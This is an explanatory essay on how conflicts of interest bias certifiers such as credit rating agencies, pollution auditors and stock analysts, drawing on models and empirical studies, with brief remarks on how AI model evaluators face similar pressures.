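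A certifier can have a reputation for strictness among users and leniency among clients because clients know more about their own products than users do. In the earlier example, where half of all products are bad but few bad ones fail, 20 certified products without a failure raised users' confidence in the certifier from 50% to 74%. If that certifier actually passes everything, about half of those products were bad, and the clients who sold them know for certain that it is lenient.

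The value of that knowledge to the certifier depends on who holds it. A single client that sold 20 products has a strong reason to bring the next one to the same certifier, whereas 20 clients that each sold one product and never returned could not reward it with more business. Frenkel uses this difference to explain why ratings inflation occurred specifically in mortgage-backed securities and in collateralised debt obligations, which repackage slices of other deals. A few issuers dominated these markets and dealt with the same agencies repeatedly. Having many small clients weakens the certifier's motive to inflate ratings, although the motive may survive if clients talk to each other, as drivers do about garages.

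*Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) quotes former Moody's executives on both reputations. One called the agency's track record "our bread and butter", and another recalled an aggressive strategy to make its culture "business-friendly".

### How much one client matters

A simple illustration shows why the number of clients matters. A certifier has n clients, each of which brings in the same profit, and one of them has a bad result. If the certifier reports it honestly, that client leaves for good and takes 1/n of the certifier's future profit with it. If the certifier inflates the result, it keeps the client, but with probability q users find out and it loses all its business. Honesty pays only if

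q ≥ 1/n.

The chance of detection must be at least 20% with five clients, but only 0.2% with 500. Organisations that evaluate AI models for a handful of companies are much closer to the five-client case.

Higher profits and greater patience make a certifier more honest in the basic reputation condition, but they make no difference here because they raise the value of the client it might lose and the value of its whole business in the same proportion. A regulator therefore could not solve this problem by letting certifiers charge more.

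The result depends on several assumptions. The table shows the chance of detection that honesty requires when one of them changes.

| Change to the example | Five clients | 500 clients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.2% |
| A client leaves after only half of bad reports | 10% | 0.1% |
| A client that leaves persuades one other to follow | 40% | 0.4% |
| A scandal costs the certifier only half its business | 40% | 0.4% |
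| The client with the bad result supplies half of all profit | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows that having many clients does not keep a certifier honest about one it depends on. With a 5% chance of detection, a certifier with one dominant client and 499 small ones would report the small clients' results honestly but inflate the dominant client's. The theory therefore predicts favouritism towards particular clients as well as a general decline in standards.

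The illustration also assumes that the certifier cannot replace a client it loses. If a certifier with five clients loses one by reporting honestly, it has four left, and its next honest report requires a 25% chance of detection. The one after that requires 33%. Replacing lost clients would prevent this increase, but new clients are scarce in a market with only a few large ones.

The chance of detection may depend on the size of the client, because users may examine a large client's certificate closely and ignore a small client's. If the chance of detection fell in proportion to a client's size, having many clients would not make the certifier more honest. A client may also be able to punish a certifier without leaving, for instance by restricting the certifier's access to information.

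### When a certifier is too accurate for its own good

Small clients who never return can still tempt a certifier to be lenient. In Bouvard and Levy's model, each client sells one product and then leaves the market. Clients pay a fixed fee in advance whatever the result, so the certifier gains nothing directly from passing a bad product. But it earns more when more sellers apply.

Good products always pass, and the certifier catches some of the bad ones. Sellers of good products want an accurate certifier, because buyers pay more when they trust the certificate. Sellers of bad products also benefit from that trust, but only if they have a reasonable chance of passing.

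We can see the effect by solving the model for a market of 1,000 sellers. Four hundred have good products, each worth 1 to buyers and between 0 and 1 to its owner. The other 600 have worthless products. Applying for a certificate costs 0.25, and no product sells without one.

| Share of bad products caught | Good applicants | Bad applicants | All applicants | Price of a certified product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
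| 25% | 33 | 89 | 122 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 300 | 0.50 |
| 67% | 200 | 200 | 400 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 300 | none | 300 | 1.00 |

Society gains most from the strictest certifier in the table, because only sales of good products create value. The certifier earns most when sellers expect it to catch two-thirds of bad products. If its reputation for accuracy is lower than it would like, it works harder to improve that reputation. If its reputation is too high, it lets more bad products through so that future sellers of bad products will think it worth applying. In the second case, concern for reputation makes the certifier less accurate than it would be if it did not care about the future.

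In Frenkel's theory, a returning client learns privately that the certifier is lenient, whereas Bouvard and Levy's certifier has a single public reputation, which good and bad sellers judge differently. More clients would weaken the incentive to be lenient in Frenkel's theory but not in Bouvard and Levy's. The flat advance fees that US reformers wanted for rating agencies would not remove the incentive in Bouvard and Levy's model, which already assumes such fees.

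The result may not hold in general. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* (2018), the later version of the paper, states only that profit "can be" highest at an intermediate level of accuracy. The model also holds the fee constant as the certifier's reputation changes. A certifier that could charge more for a stricter certificate might be happy to lose the bad applicants.

Competition helps in this model if each seller can use only one certifier. Sellers of good products choose the more accurate certifier, and sellers of bad products have to follow them. If sellers can hold two certificates, both certifiers serve the same clients, and each prefers to be less accurate than a monopolist would be because the other also catches bad products. In the example, two certifiers that make independent errors each need to catch only 42% of bad products to catch 67% between them.

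### Favours for large issuers

Structured products provide the most direct test of whether large clients get better results. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, studied 672 deals issued between 1999 and 2011, 620 of them European. For each deal, they measured how much business the issuer had given each rating agency in the surrounding 12 months. They also converted the deal's ratings into the average interest margin investors would normally demand for such ratings, so a lower margin means better ratings.

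Large issuers might get better ratings because they are more skilled or have better reputations. To allow for this, Efing and Hau compared how different agencies treated the same issuer. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch over the period. They also controlled for late payments on the underlying loans and for insurance and other protections.

Agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. An increase of one standard deviation in shared business was associated with a 41% reduction in the margin implied by the ratings. For an average deal, that meant a fall from 0.10 to 0.06 percentage points. The effect was stronger for deals with more slices, which are harder for outsiders to check. It was also nearly three times as strong in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 as before the boom and after the crisis.

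A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Across all the deals that S&P rated, the average cushion beneath the AAA bonds was 35%, but for the top tenth of its clients it was 28%. Better loans do not explain the difference, because nine months after issue, 1.9% of the loans behind these clients' deals were at least 90 days late, compared with 1.6% across all deals for which Efing and Hau had data. The pattern is the same for Moody's and Fitch.

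The favourable ratings may have come before the business, with issuers sending more work to agencies that already rated their deals generously. Comparing agencies' treatment of the same issuer does not rule this out. If an agency is generous in order to attract such issuers, this is still the behaviour that Frenkel describes. But an agency's method might happen to suit one issuer's type of loan, and the issuer would then choose that agency without receiving any favour. Efing and Hau also measure only relative favours, so their results cannot show how inaccurate ratings were in general.

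Other evidence makes the innocent explanation less likely. Efing and Hau cite a US Justice Department complaint about a 2004 S&P memorandum that gave client-relationship managers a role in discussions of rating criteria. They also cite Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez (2013), who found that banks that gave an agency more structured-finance business received better ratings of their own creditworthiness from it, which the agency's method for judging mortgage deals would not explain.

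In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, which Efing and Hau discuss, He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found that investors demanded higher yields on mortgage-backed securities from issuers with a large market share. This suggests that at least some investors suspected that large issuers' ratings were too generous. If so, the agencies' double reputation was already incomplete, although large issuers could still benefit wherever a rule required a high rating.

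Ratings also performed worse in the type of business that earned the most. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's ratings by Cornaggia and colleagues. In that study, structured products were the agency's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008 and defaulted unusually often for their ratings. This comparison is weaker evidence of favours to particular clients, because structured products were also newer and harder to rate than ordinary bonds.

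A large client can offer a future job to the analyst as well as future fees to the agency. The analyst alone would benefit from the job, while the agency would suffer most of the damage if the rating proved wrong, so the analyst may be tempted to favor the client even when the agency is not. But a bank that wants to hire a skilled analyst may look for a record of accurate ratings, which would give ambitious analysts a reason to do better work. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare analysts' ratings of their future employers with their ratings of other clients.

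### Auditors whom the factories could not choose

Studies of credit ratings can show that large clients get better results, but not what would happen if clients could no longer choose their certifier. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested this as part of a larger package of reforms. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how private auditors inspected factories.

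Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The scheme's safeguards included a rule that an audit firm could inspect the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

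The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
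3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of these factories, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Auditors had reported 85% of these factories' readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 56% were.

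| | Factory chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" in the table means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The cluster of readings in that range suggests that auditors invented figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. The reforms made this less common but did not end it.

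In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and the reformed systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reformed one. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

Factories under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

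The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The threat was real because the regulator had disconnected water or electricity at about one in ten of the factories in the year before the experiment. More honest reports might have done little to reduce pollution if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

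Every factory in the reformed group got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would do little alone. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. Without rechecks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor, or the auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the measurements.

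In the n-client illustration, random assignment removes the cost of losing a client after an honest report, and rechecks raise the chance of detection. Either change should encourage honesty, but the illustration leaves out bribes and the cost of doing the work, so each reform may be less effective on its own than it appears here.

The timing of the fourth part, which tied auditors' pay to accuracy, gives some evidence that it had an effect of its own. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay scheme began. This suggests that the scheme made auditors more truthful, but it is weaker evidence than the main results because every auditor in the group faced the scheme at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that rechecks mattered. Among factories that still chose their own auditors,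 reports became more accurate when another of the audit firm's clients had recently been rechecked.

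## Stock analysts who depend on access to managers

The Gujarat reform made audits more honest by no longer letting factories choose or pay their auditors. Stock analysts, by comparison, are usually not paid by the companies they cover, but still tend to write favourable reports. Analysts at investment banks and brokers study listed companies, forecast their earnings and advise investors to buy, hold or sell the shares. Their employers earn trading commissions from investors who value the research. At one point in the share boom that ended in 2000, 74% of recommendations were to buy and only 2% were to sell, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004).

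### Three sources of optimism

Stock analysts are too optimistic partly because their banks want underwriting business. Banks earn fees for selling a company's new shares to investors, and a favourable report can help a bank win that work and sell the shares at a high price. If this were the only cause, analysts would be too optimistic only about companies that hire their bank or might hire it.

Another explanation for analysts' optimism is their need for access to managers. Managers know more about next quarter's earnings than any outsider, so an analyst who can telephone the finance director has an advantage over one who cannot. Managers can therefore use access as a reward. It costs the company little, and they can withdraw it without giving a reason, much as AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see. Access also makes analysts better at their job, so a regulator cannot simply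 ban it as it could a bribe. If this explanation is right, analysts should be optimistic even at brokers that do no underwriting.

Optimism can also arise because analysts choose which companies to cover. If ten analysts study a company and the three who dislike it decide not to cover it, the seven published opinions will be too favourable on average, even if all seven are sincere. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) cites McNichols and O'Brien for this explanation. It also cites a survey in which investment professionals thought conflicts of interest were a better explanation, but only about 30 people took part.

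### Why a biased forecast can be more accurate

Lim (2001) argued in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* that some optimism is rational even for an analyst who wants to be as accurate as possible. Optimism adds an error, but it also pleases managers, who respond with information that removes other errors. Lim's model measures accuracy by squared error, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones.

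A simple example shows the trade-off. Suppose an analyst without access typically misses a company's earnings by 10 cents per share, which is an average squared error of 100. If the analyst adds b cents of optimism to an honest forecast, managers provide information that reduces this figure by 8b. The expected squared error is then

100 − 8b + b².

| Optimism added, in cents | Error from missing information | Error from optimism | Total |
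|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 84 | 4 | 88 |
| 4 | 68 | 16 | 84 |
| 6 | 52 | 36 | 88 |
| 8 | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The analyst does best by adding 4 cents to the forecast. If managers gave half as much information for each cent of optimism, the best amount would be 2 cents. Lim's model likewise predicts that bias varies with the characteristics of analysts and companies, and data on individual analysts' forecasts fit this prediction.

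Investors who know that the analyst adds 4 cents can subtract them, leaving an error of 68. That is smaller than the error of an honest analyst without access. But the example assumes that the analyst adds the same amount whatever the managers reveal. If access depends on hiding a particular piece of bad news, investors do not know which forecasts to correct. A recommendation to buy is also harder to adjust than an earnings figure.

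Dependence on access can also weaken reputational discipline. Investors judge analysts partly by their accuracy, which depends partly on access to managers. An honest report on a weak company can therefore hurt an analyst's reputation, because losing access to its managers makes later forecasts less accurate.

### How managers treat unfavourable analysts

Researchers cannot listen to private calls between managers and analysts, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for the calls' effects on analysts' forecasts. They assumed that analysts who receive more information from managers become more accurate relative to other analysts. In roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, analysts who upgraded a company improved their relative accuracy significantly more than those who downgraded one.

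Matsumoto said managers can shut out an analyst by barring the analyst from meetings, canceling appointments, not returning phone calls, or refusing to answer the analyst's questions on conference calls (University of Washington, *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations*, 2006).

The difference in accuracy existed before October 2000 but not afterwards. Regulation Fair Disclosure (Reg FD) took effect that month. This US rule stops companies from giving important unpublished information to selected analysts or investors before everyone else. The timing supports the idea that access caused the difference. However, the data cover only about 20 months under the rule, compared with seven years before it, so Chen and Matsumoto were less likely to detect any remaining favouritism.

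*The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management* (Ke and Yu, 2006) is the most direct test of whether access matters without underwriting. Ke and Yu studied forecasts from 1983 to mid-2000 to find which kind of bias managers reward. Executives can usually sell their own shares only after an earnings announcement, so they want high forecasts then to support the share price. Just before the next announcement, they want low forecasts that the company can beat.

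Analysts whose forecasts started too high and ended too low were more accurate than other analysts, and their employers were less likely to fire them. Both effects were stronger at companies whose executives sold many shares and whose earnings were hard to predict. Managers benefit more from a favourable forecast when they are selling shares, and analysts benefit more from access when earnings are hard to predict. The effects also appeared at brokers with no investment banking business.

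Those brokers still earned commissions, which could give them another reason to be optimistic, since good news attracts new buyers. But a broker promoting shares would have little use for a forecast that ended too low. The need for access fits the pattern better, although Ke and Yu inferred access from accuracy rather than observing it. They also could not rule out that underwriting explained part of the effect at investment banks.

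Favouritism continued in public after Reg FD. Companies discuss their results on conference calls that anyone can hear, but managers choose who may ask questions. An answer can be more useful to the analyst who asked than to other listeners, because that analyst may combine it with private information. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, used transcripts from after Reg FD and found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Only less prestigious analysts lost opportunities to ask questions on a company's calls after downgrading it. Ignoring an analyst whom many investors follow may hurt the company.

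Choosing who asks questions may also help managers hide bad news. According to *Playing Favorites*, companies that gave more of the questions to bullish analysts tended to perform worse afterwards. The study describes a call at the packaging company Sealed Air in which the questioners mostly complimented the company on its quarter and did not press it about the next one. One of them had published her concerns beforehand, which presumably gave managers time to prepare their answers.

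### What optimism did for careers

Hong and Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts at roughly 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. They treated a move to one of the ten most prestigious houses as a promotion and a move away from one as a demotion. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, the most accurate tenth were about 52% more likely than others to be promoted, and the least accurate tenth were about 62% more likely to be demoted.

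Optimistic analysts had better careers even after Hong and Kubik controlled for accuracy. The 10% of analysts who most often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. But fewer than 3% of experienced analysts at other houses moved up in an average year, so the 90% increase amounts to about 2.5 percentage points.

Underwriting seems to have strengthened the reward for optimism. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own bank had underwritten, their risk of demotion depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Accuracy also mattered less in 1996–2000 than before, and optimism may have mattered more. These comparisons are statistically weaker than the main result, and they do not show whether employers valued optimism for the banking business it attracted, the trading it encouraged or the access it secured.

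*It's Showtime* gives some evidence that access to managers has a value of its own. It found that analysts whom companies let ask questions early in earnings calls spent less time unemployed after leaving a broker. Early participation helped more with getting jobs at other brokers and banks than at investment funds.

### The Global Settlement of 2003

In April 2003 US regulators completed a settlement with ten firms over investment bankers' influence on research. The firms were Bear Stearns, Credit Suisse First Boston, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Piper Jaffray, Salomon Smith Barney and UBS Warburg. Deutsche Bank Securities and Thomas Weisel Partners accepted substantially the same terms in 2004.

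Regulators alleged that from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 all ten firms had let bankers exert improper influence over analysts. The Government Accountability Office's *Securities Research* (2012) describes the methods. Bankers evaluated analysts' work, influenced which companies they covered and implicitly promised favourable research to potential clients. Analysts' pay depended partly on how much banking revenue they helped bring in. Regulators also accused Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney of issuing fraudulent reports. The firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

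The US securities regulator, the SEC, reported in *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) that the ten firms had agreed to pay $1,387.5 million. This included $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in surrendered improper profits, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Salomon Smith Barney paid the most, $400 million.

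The firms also had to change how they worked:

- They separated research from banking physically and restricted contact between the two departments.
- Bankers lost their say over analysts' pay, performance reviews and choice of companies to cover.
- Analysts could no longer help to pitch for banking business or market new shares.
- Senior managers set the research budget without regard to banking revenue.
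- Each firm published its analysts' past ratings and price targets.

For five years, each firm also had to give its customers research from at least three independent providers. An independent consultant chose what to buy, so the firm paid for the research without controlling who produced it. This resembles the central fund and assigned auditors in Gujarat. But independent analysts could still benefit from talking to managers, and the settlement gave them no right to that access.

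### Fewer buy recommendations, but less information

In a study of 438,000 stock recommendations, Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006, *Buys, Holds, and Sells*) found that buys fell from a peak of 74% to 42% by June 2003, while sells rose from 2% to 17%. The settlement cannot have caused most of the change, because nearly half of the fall in buys happened in the second half of 2002, when a separate industry rule, NASD Rule 2711, began to require brokers to publish the percentages of their ratings that were buys, holds and sells. The decline had started in mid-2000, when share prices were falling, so part of it probably had nothing to do with regulation.

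Publishing the percentages helps investors interpret a rating. Barber and colleagues found that shares newly upgraded to buy by the brokers with the fewest buy ratings outperformed those upgraded by the brokers with the most, by an average of 0.5 percentage points a month. Shares downgraded by the brokers with the most buy ratings did worse than those downgraded by the brokers with the fewest, since a downgrade was more informative when it came from a broker that was usually positive.

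*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations from before and after the reforms of September 2002. Before the reforms, analysts were more likely to recommend a company if their bank had recently helped it sell shares. Afterwards this link largely disappeared, although analysts at those banks were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations.

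However, Kadan and colleagues found that recommendations became less informative overall after the reforms. Many brokers replaced five grades with three, an example of coarse disclosure. Buy recommendations became rarer and more informative, but neutral and negative ones became more common and less informative. A likely reason is that before the reforms, an analyst who issued a sell recommendation when almost nobody else did must have been very sure of it, whereas brokers under pressure to publish more balanced ratings could downgrade a company without fresh bad news.

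Other studies disagree about whether information was lost. The GAO reviewed four studies. Three found that recommendations were equally or less informative after the reforms, and one found that the market reacted more strongly to them. An institutional money manager told the GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better.

Analysts have since restored some of the missing detail by naming their best ideas "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* found that these had greater investment value than ordinary buy recommendations, but that the companies picked were more likely to be clients of the analyst's bank. Unlike individual investors, institutional investors could tell the good picks from the bad.

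Alert investors may also have seen through much of the earlier bias. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, found that share prices reacted less to upgrades from analysts with conflicts of interest, even during the boom. But even if prices are right on average, investors who trust the recommendations can still lose money. The GAO cites evidence from De Franco, Lu and Vasvari that misleading recommendations transferred wealth from individuals to institutions.

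### How the settlement ended

The settlement's terms no longer bind the firms. Most firms' duty to provide independent research expired in July 2009. In 2010 a court removed or changed other terms, mostly where industry rules already had similar requirements. In 2025 the firms asked to end the remaining terms, and the SEC consented that December, according to its announcement, *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The court has since approved the change.

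The main replacement for the settlement is Rule 2241, which dates from 2015 and was issued by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Cook, explains that the rule still bars bankers from supervising analysts, reviewing their draft reports or influencing their pay. It covers more than 250 firms that the settlement did not. Research and banking staff no longer need a chaperone present whenever they communicate.

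Arthur Levitt, a former head of the SEC, warned that ending the settlement could corrupt research again. Cook replied that the settlement had not prevented such conduct, since analysts at several of the settlement firms had improperly sought business from a company planning to sell shares in 2014. The settlement was therefore imperfect, but the chaperones may still have made a difference. Cook also has a stake in the argument, as head of the body that wrote the replacement.

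### Whether removing payment removes the bias

The evidence suggests that the reforms weakened the link between underwriting and favourable recommendations but did not end analysts' optimism. *Brokers' Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations* (2013) examined 50 large brokers between 2003 and 2011. The share of buy recommendations rose over the period, while the share of those recommendations that went to banking clients fell. Market conditions may explain some of the rise, but banking clients do not seem to have driven it.

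Access to managers may be one reason optimism survived. The settlement bound only the banks, so companies remained free to ignore an analyst who downgraded them. In a survey of 365 analysts, Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) found that analysts considered private phone calls their most useful contact with senior managers and good relations with management fundamental to their success. Analysts' pay could also still depend on the whole firm's profits, including those from banking, so the remaining optimism can't be attributed to access alone.

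Reg FD limits what companies can offer a favoured analyst. Suppose that in the earlier example managers can no longer reward optimism. If they publish what they used to say in private, every analyst can make an unbiased forecast with an error of 68. If they stop sharing it with anyone, the bias disappears but the error rises to 100, which is worse than the biased forecast's 84. The rule therefore improves forecasts only if companies publish enough of what they once shared selectively.

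A study by Barniv and colleagues, which the GAO reviewed, suggests that both kinds of remedy helped. It compared analysts' recommendations with the share values implied by their earnings forecasts. Before Reg FD, analysts tended to give better recommendations to shares that looked worse value on those forecasts. This relationship weakened after Reg FD and reversed after the reforms of 2002 and 2003. The share boom ended over the same years, so the timing alone cannot show how much each reform contributed.

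Managers also still have something to offer under Reg FD, which lets them give an analyst facts that are unimportant alone but useful when combined with what the analyst already knows. One of the survey's researchers told IR Impact (*Inside the black box of analyst decision making*, 2014) that managers still appeared to give valuable information selectively in private conversations.

Brokers can also secure access by hosting conferences where investors meet managers, though a company that dislikes a downgrade can decline the next invitation. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014) found that share prices moved more when analysts at host brokers changed a recommendation than when other analysts did, especially in the days after a conference. The host brokers' earnings forecasts were also more accurate.

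## Unsolicited ratings as discipline and as retaliation

Credit rating agencies can issue unsolicited ratings, which the rated company neither requested nor paid for. The company cannot stop publication, just as it can refuse to talk to an analyst who downgrades it but cannot stop the analyst from publishing. *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2013) puts the unsolicited share of S&P's ratings at about 10% between 2004 and 2011. The share is much higher in some earlier samples from outside the United States.

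S&P has described unsolicited ratings, for which the issuer does not pay, as a service to investors who want more companies rated. Some issuers call them "hostile ratings" and suspect that agencies use them to punish companies that decline to pay. In 2005 Chester Spatt, then chief economist of the SEC, called the practice puzzling, because a company that gets a free rating has less reason to buy one. He suggested that the practice would make sense if unpaid ratings were less favourable than paid ones.

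A rating agency may use unsolicited ratings to discipline clients, by exposing results they would rather hide, or to retaliate against them for not paying. Fulghieri and colleagues show that one policy can do both.

### How a threat can support a reputation for honesty

Their model has a single agency and two periods. As in the model by Mathis and colleagues, investors do not know whether the agency is honest or will lie when it pays to, which Fulghieri and colleagues call opportunistic. Each period has four steps:

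1. A firm with a project, which may be good or bad, decides whether to request a rating. If it does, the agency learns the project's quality. If it does not, the agency finds out only some of the time.
2. The agency privately offers the firm a favourable or an unfavourable rating for a fee.
3. The firm pays and the agency publishes the rating, or the firm declines. If it declines, the agency can publish an unsolicited rating, which need not match its offer, or publish nothing.
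4. Investors decide whether to fund the project. If they do, they later see whether it succeeds.

No firm pays for an unfavourable rating, so every paid rating is favourable. An opportunistic agency sells some favourable ratings to firms with bad projects.

Once a firm has declined, the agency has lost the fee, so the threat of an unfavourable rating is credible only if the agency gains by carrying it out. It does gain, because unfavourable ratings make it look honest. An honest agency gives one to every bad project it knows about, whereas an opportunistic agency sells favourable ratings to a share p of them. If investors' confidence that the agency is honest starts at μ, an unfavourable unsolicited rating raises it to

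μ/(μ + (1 − μ)(1 − p)).

Suppose μ and p are both 50%, 40% of projects are good, and good projects succeed 80% of the time while bad ones always fail. For simplicity, suppose also that the agency learns the quality of every project.

| What investors see | Confidence that the agency is honest |
|---|---|
| Unfavourable unsolicited rating | 67% |
| No rating | 50% |
| Favourable rating, and the project succeeds | 50% |
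| Favourable rating, and the project fails | 17% |

An unfavourable rating improves the agency's reputation even if the project is good, because the firm then cannot raise money and investors never see the project succeed. Fulghieri and colleagues argue that the threat of such a rating would remain credible even if some of these firms found funding, because investors would attribute a success to luck. This argument is less convincing for an agency that rates many good firms unfavourably, since investors would eventually notice how many of them succeed.

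In equilibrium the agency never has to carry out the threat against a good firm, because every good firm buys a favourable rating. Unsolicited ratings go only to bad projects, so they are lower than paid ratings but accurate.

This equilibrium requires investors to start with fairly low confidence in the agency. If the agency were very likely to be honest, a good firm could decline to pay and still expect a favourable rating.

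### What the threat does to fees and standards

The agency's fee is a share γ of the value that a favourable rating adds:

fee = γ × (value with a favourable rating − value after declining).

If the agency can issue only paid ratings, a firm that declines to buy one still has some value, because investors cannot tell it from a firm that has no project yet but may have a good one later. An unfavourable unsolicited rating lets investors tell the two apart and reduces the declining firm's value to zero, so firms will pay more to avoid one.

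In the next example, a firm with a favourable rating is worth 100 after paying for its investment. An unrated firm is worth less as γ rises, because the agency will take more of the gain from any later project.

| Agency's share of the gain (γ) | Value of an unrated firm | Fee with paid ratings only | Fee with unsolicited ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 90% | 4 | 86 | 90 |

A higher fee makes it more tempting to sell a favourable rating to a bad firm. But unsolicited ratings also increase the reward for refusing. If the agency refuses and publishes nothing, investors may think the firm had no project. An unfavourable rating shows them that the agency passed up a fee.

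Which effect is stronger depends on γ. An agency that takes 90% of the gain can raise its fee by only 4% in the example, so the reputational effect is likely to dominate and standards improve. An agency that takes half can raise its fee by 25%, and may inflate more ratings than before. Fulghieri and colleagues measure welfare by the net value of the projects that investors fund, so welfare falls as rating inflation rises. The agency gains whether inflation rises or falls. These results hold only for some parameter values, and other equilibria may exist.

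Competition may strengthen the case for unsolicited ratings. In the model in *Race to the Top* (Wang and Xu, 2015), more competition increases rating inflation when agencies can issue only paid ratings, but reduces it when they can also issue unsolicited ones.

### Why unsolicited ratings tend to be lower

Most studies find that unsolicited ratings are lower on average than paid ones. This may be because weaker firms are less willing to buy a rating (self-selection), because agencies are cautious when they have only public information, or because agencies are punishing firms that do not pay.

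Missing information makes an agency's estimates less precise, but the errors could go in either direction. It lowers ratings on average only if the agency responds to uncertainty by rounding down.

Researchers can test these explanations by comparing default rates among firms with the same grade. If unsolicited ratings are too low, the firms that receive them should default less often than firms that paid for the same grade.

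| Explanation | Unsolicited rating, given the firm's risk | Later defaults at the same grade |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Accurate | About the same |
| Caution | Too low | Fewer |
| Punishment | Too low | Fewer |

The test can therefore separate self-selection from the other two explanations, but it can't separate caution from punishment.

There is good evidence of some self-selection. Poon (2003) studied S&P's ratings of companies in 15 countries from 1998 to 2000. Just over half of the ratings were unsolicited. Fulghieri and colleagues report that companies without a paid rating had weaker finances, and that 68% of speculative-grade ratings in the sample were unsolicited, compared with 45% of investment-grade ratings. *Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Poon and Chan, 2010) likewise found that larger, more profitable and less indebted companies were more likely to seek a rating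 from S&P.

Poon found that self-selection did not explain the whole gap between solicited and unsolicited ratings, and concluded that unsolicited ratings were biased downwards. Van Roy (2013) reached a similar conclusion from two samples of banks, one rated by Fitch and the other by S&P. Unsolicited ratings were lower even among banks with similar observable characteristics, which Van Roy attributed to the agencies' reliance on public information. These comparisons depend on how well the researchers measured each company's risk, because a weakness that the agency noticed but the researchers missed would look like bias.

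Tests based on later performance avoid this problem, but their results conflict. Gan (2004) examined new US bond issues and found no significant difference in later performance between issuers with paid and unsolicited ratings, which favours self-selection. Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010), whose international sample included ratings from 2000 to 2005, could not reject punishment as an explanation. According to Gibert's *Solicited versus Unsolicited Ratings* (2020), they found that banks with unsolicited ratings later had lower default rates. That suggests the banks' ratings were too low, which could reflect either caution or punishment.

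*Are unsolicited ratings biased?* (Byoun, Fulkerson and colleagues, 2014) used share prices instead of defaults. Companies' shares performed poorly in the long run after a new unsolicited rating but not after a new paid one, which is hard to explain if the unsolicited ratings were too low. Share prices give researchers more data because defaults are rare, but they measure credit risk less directly.

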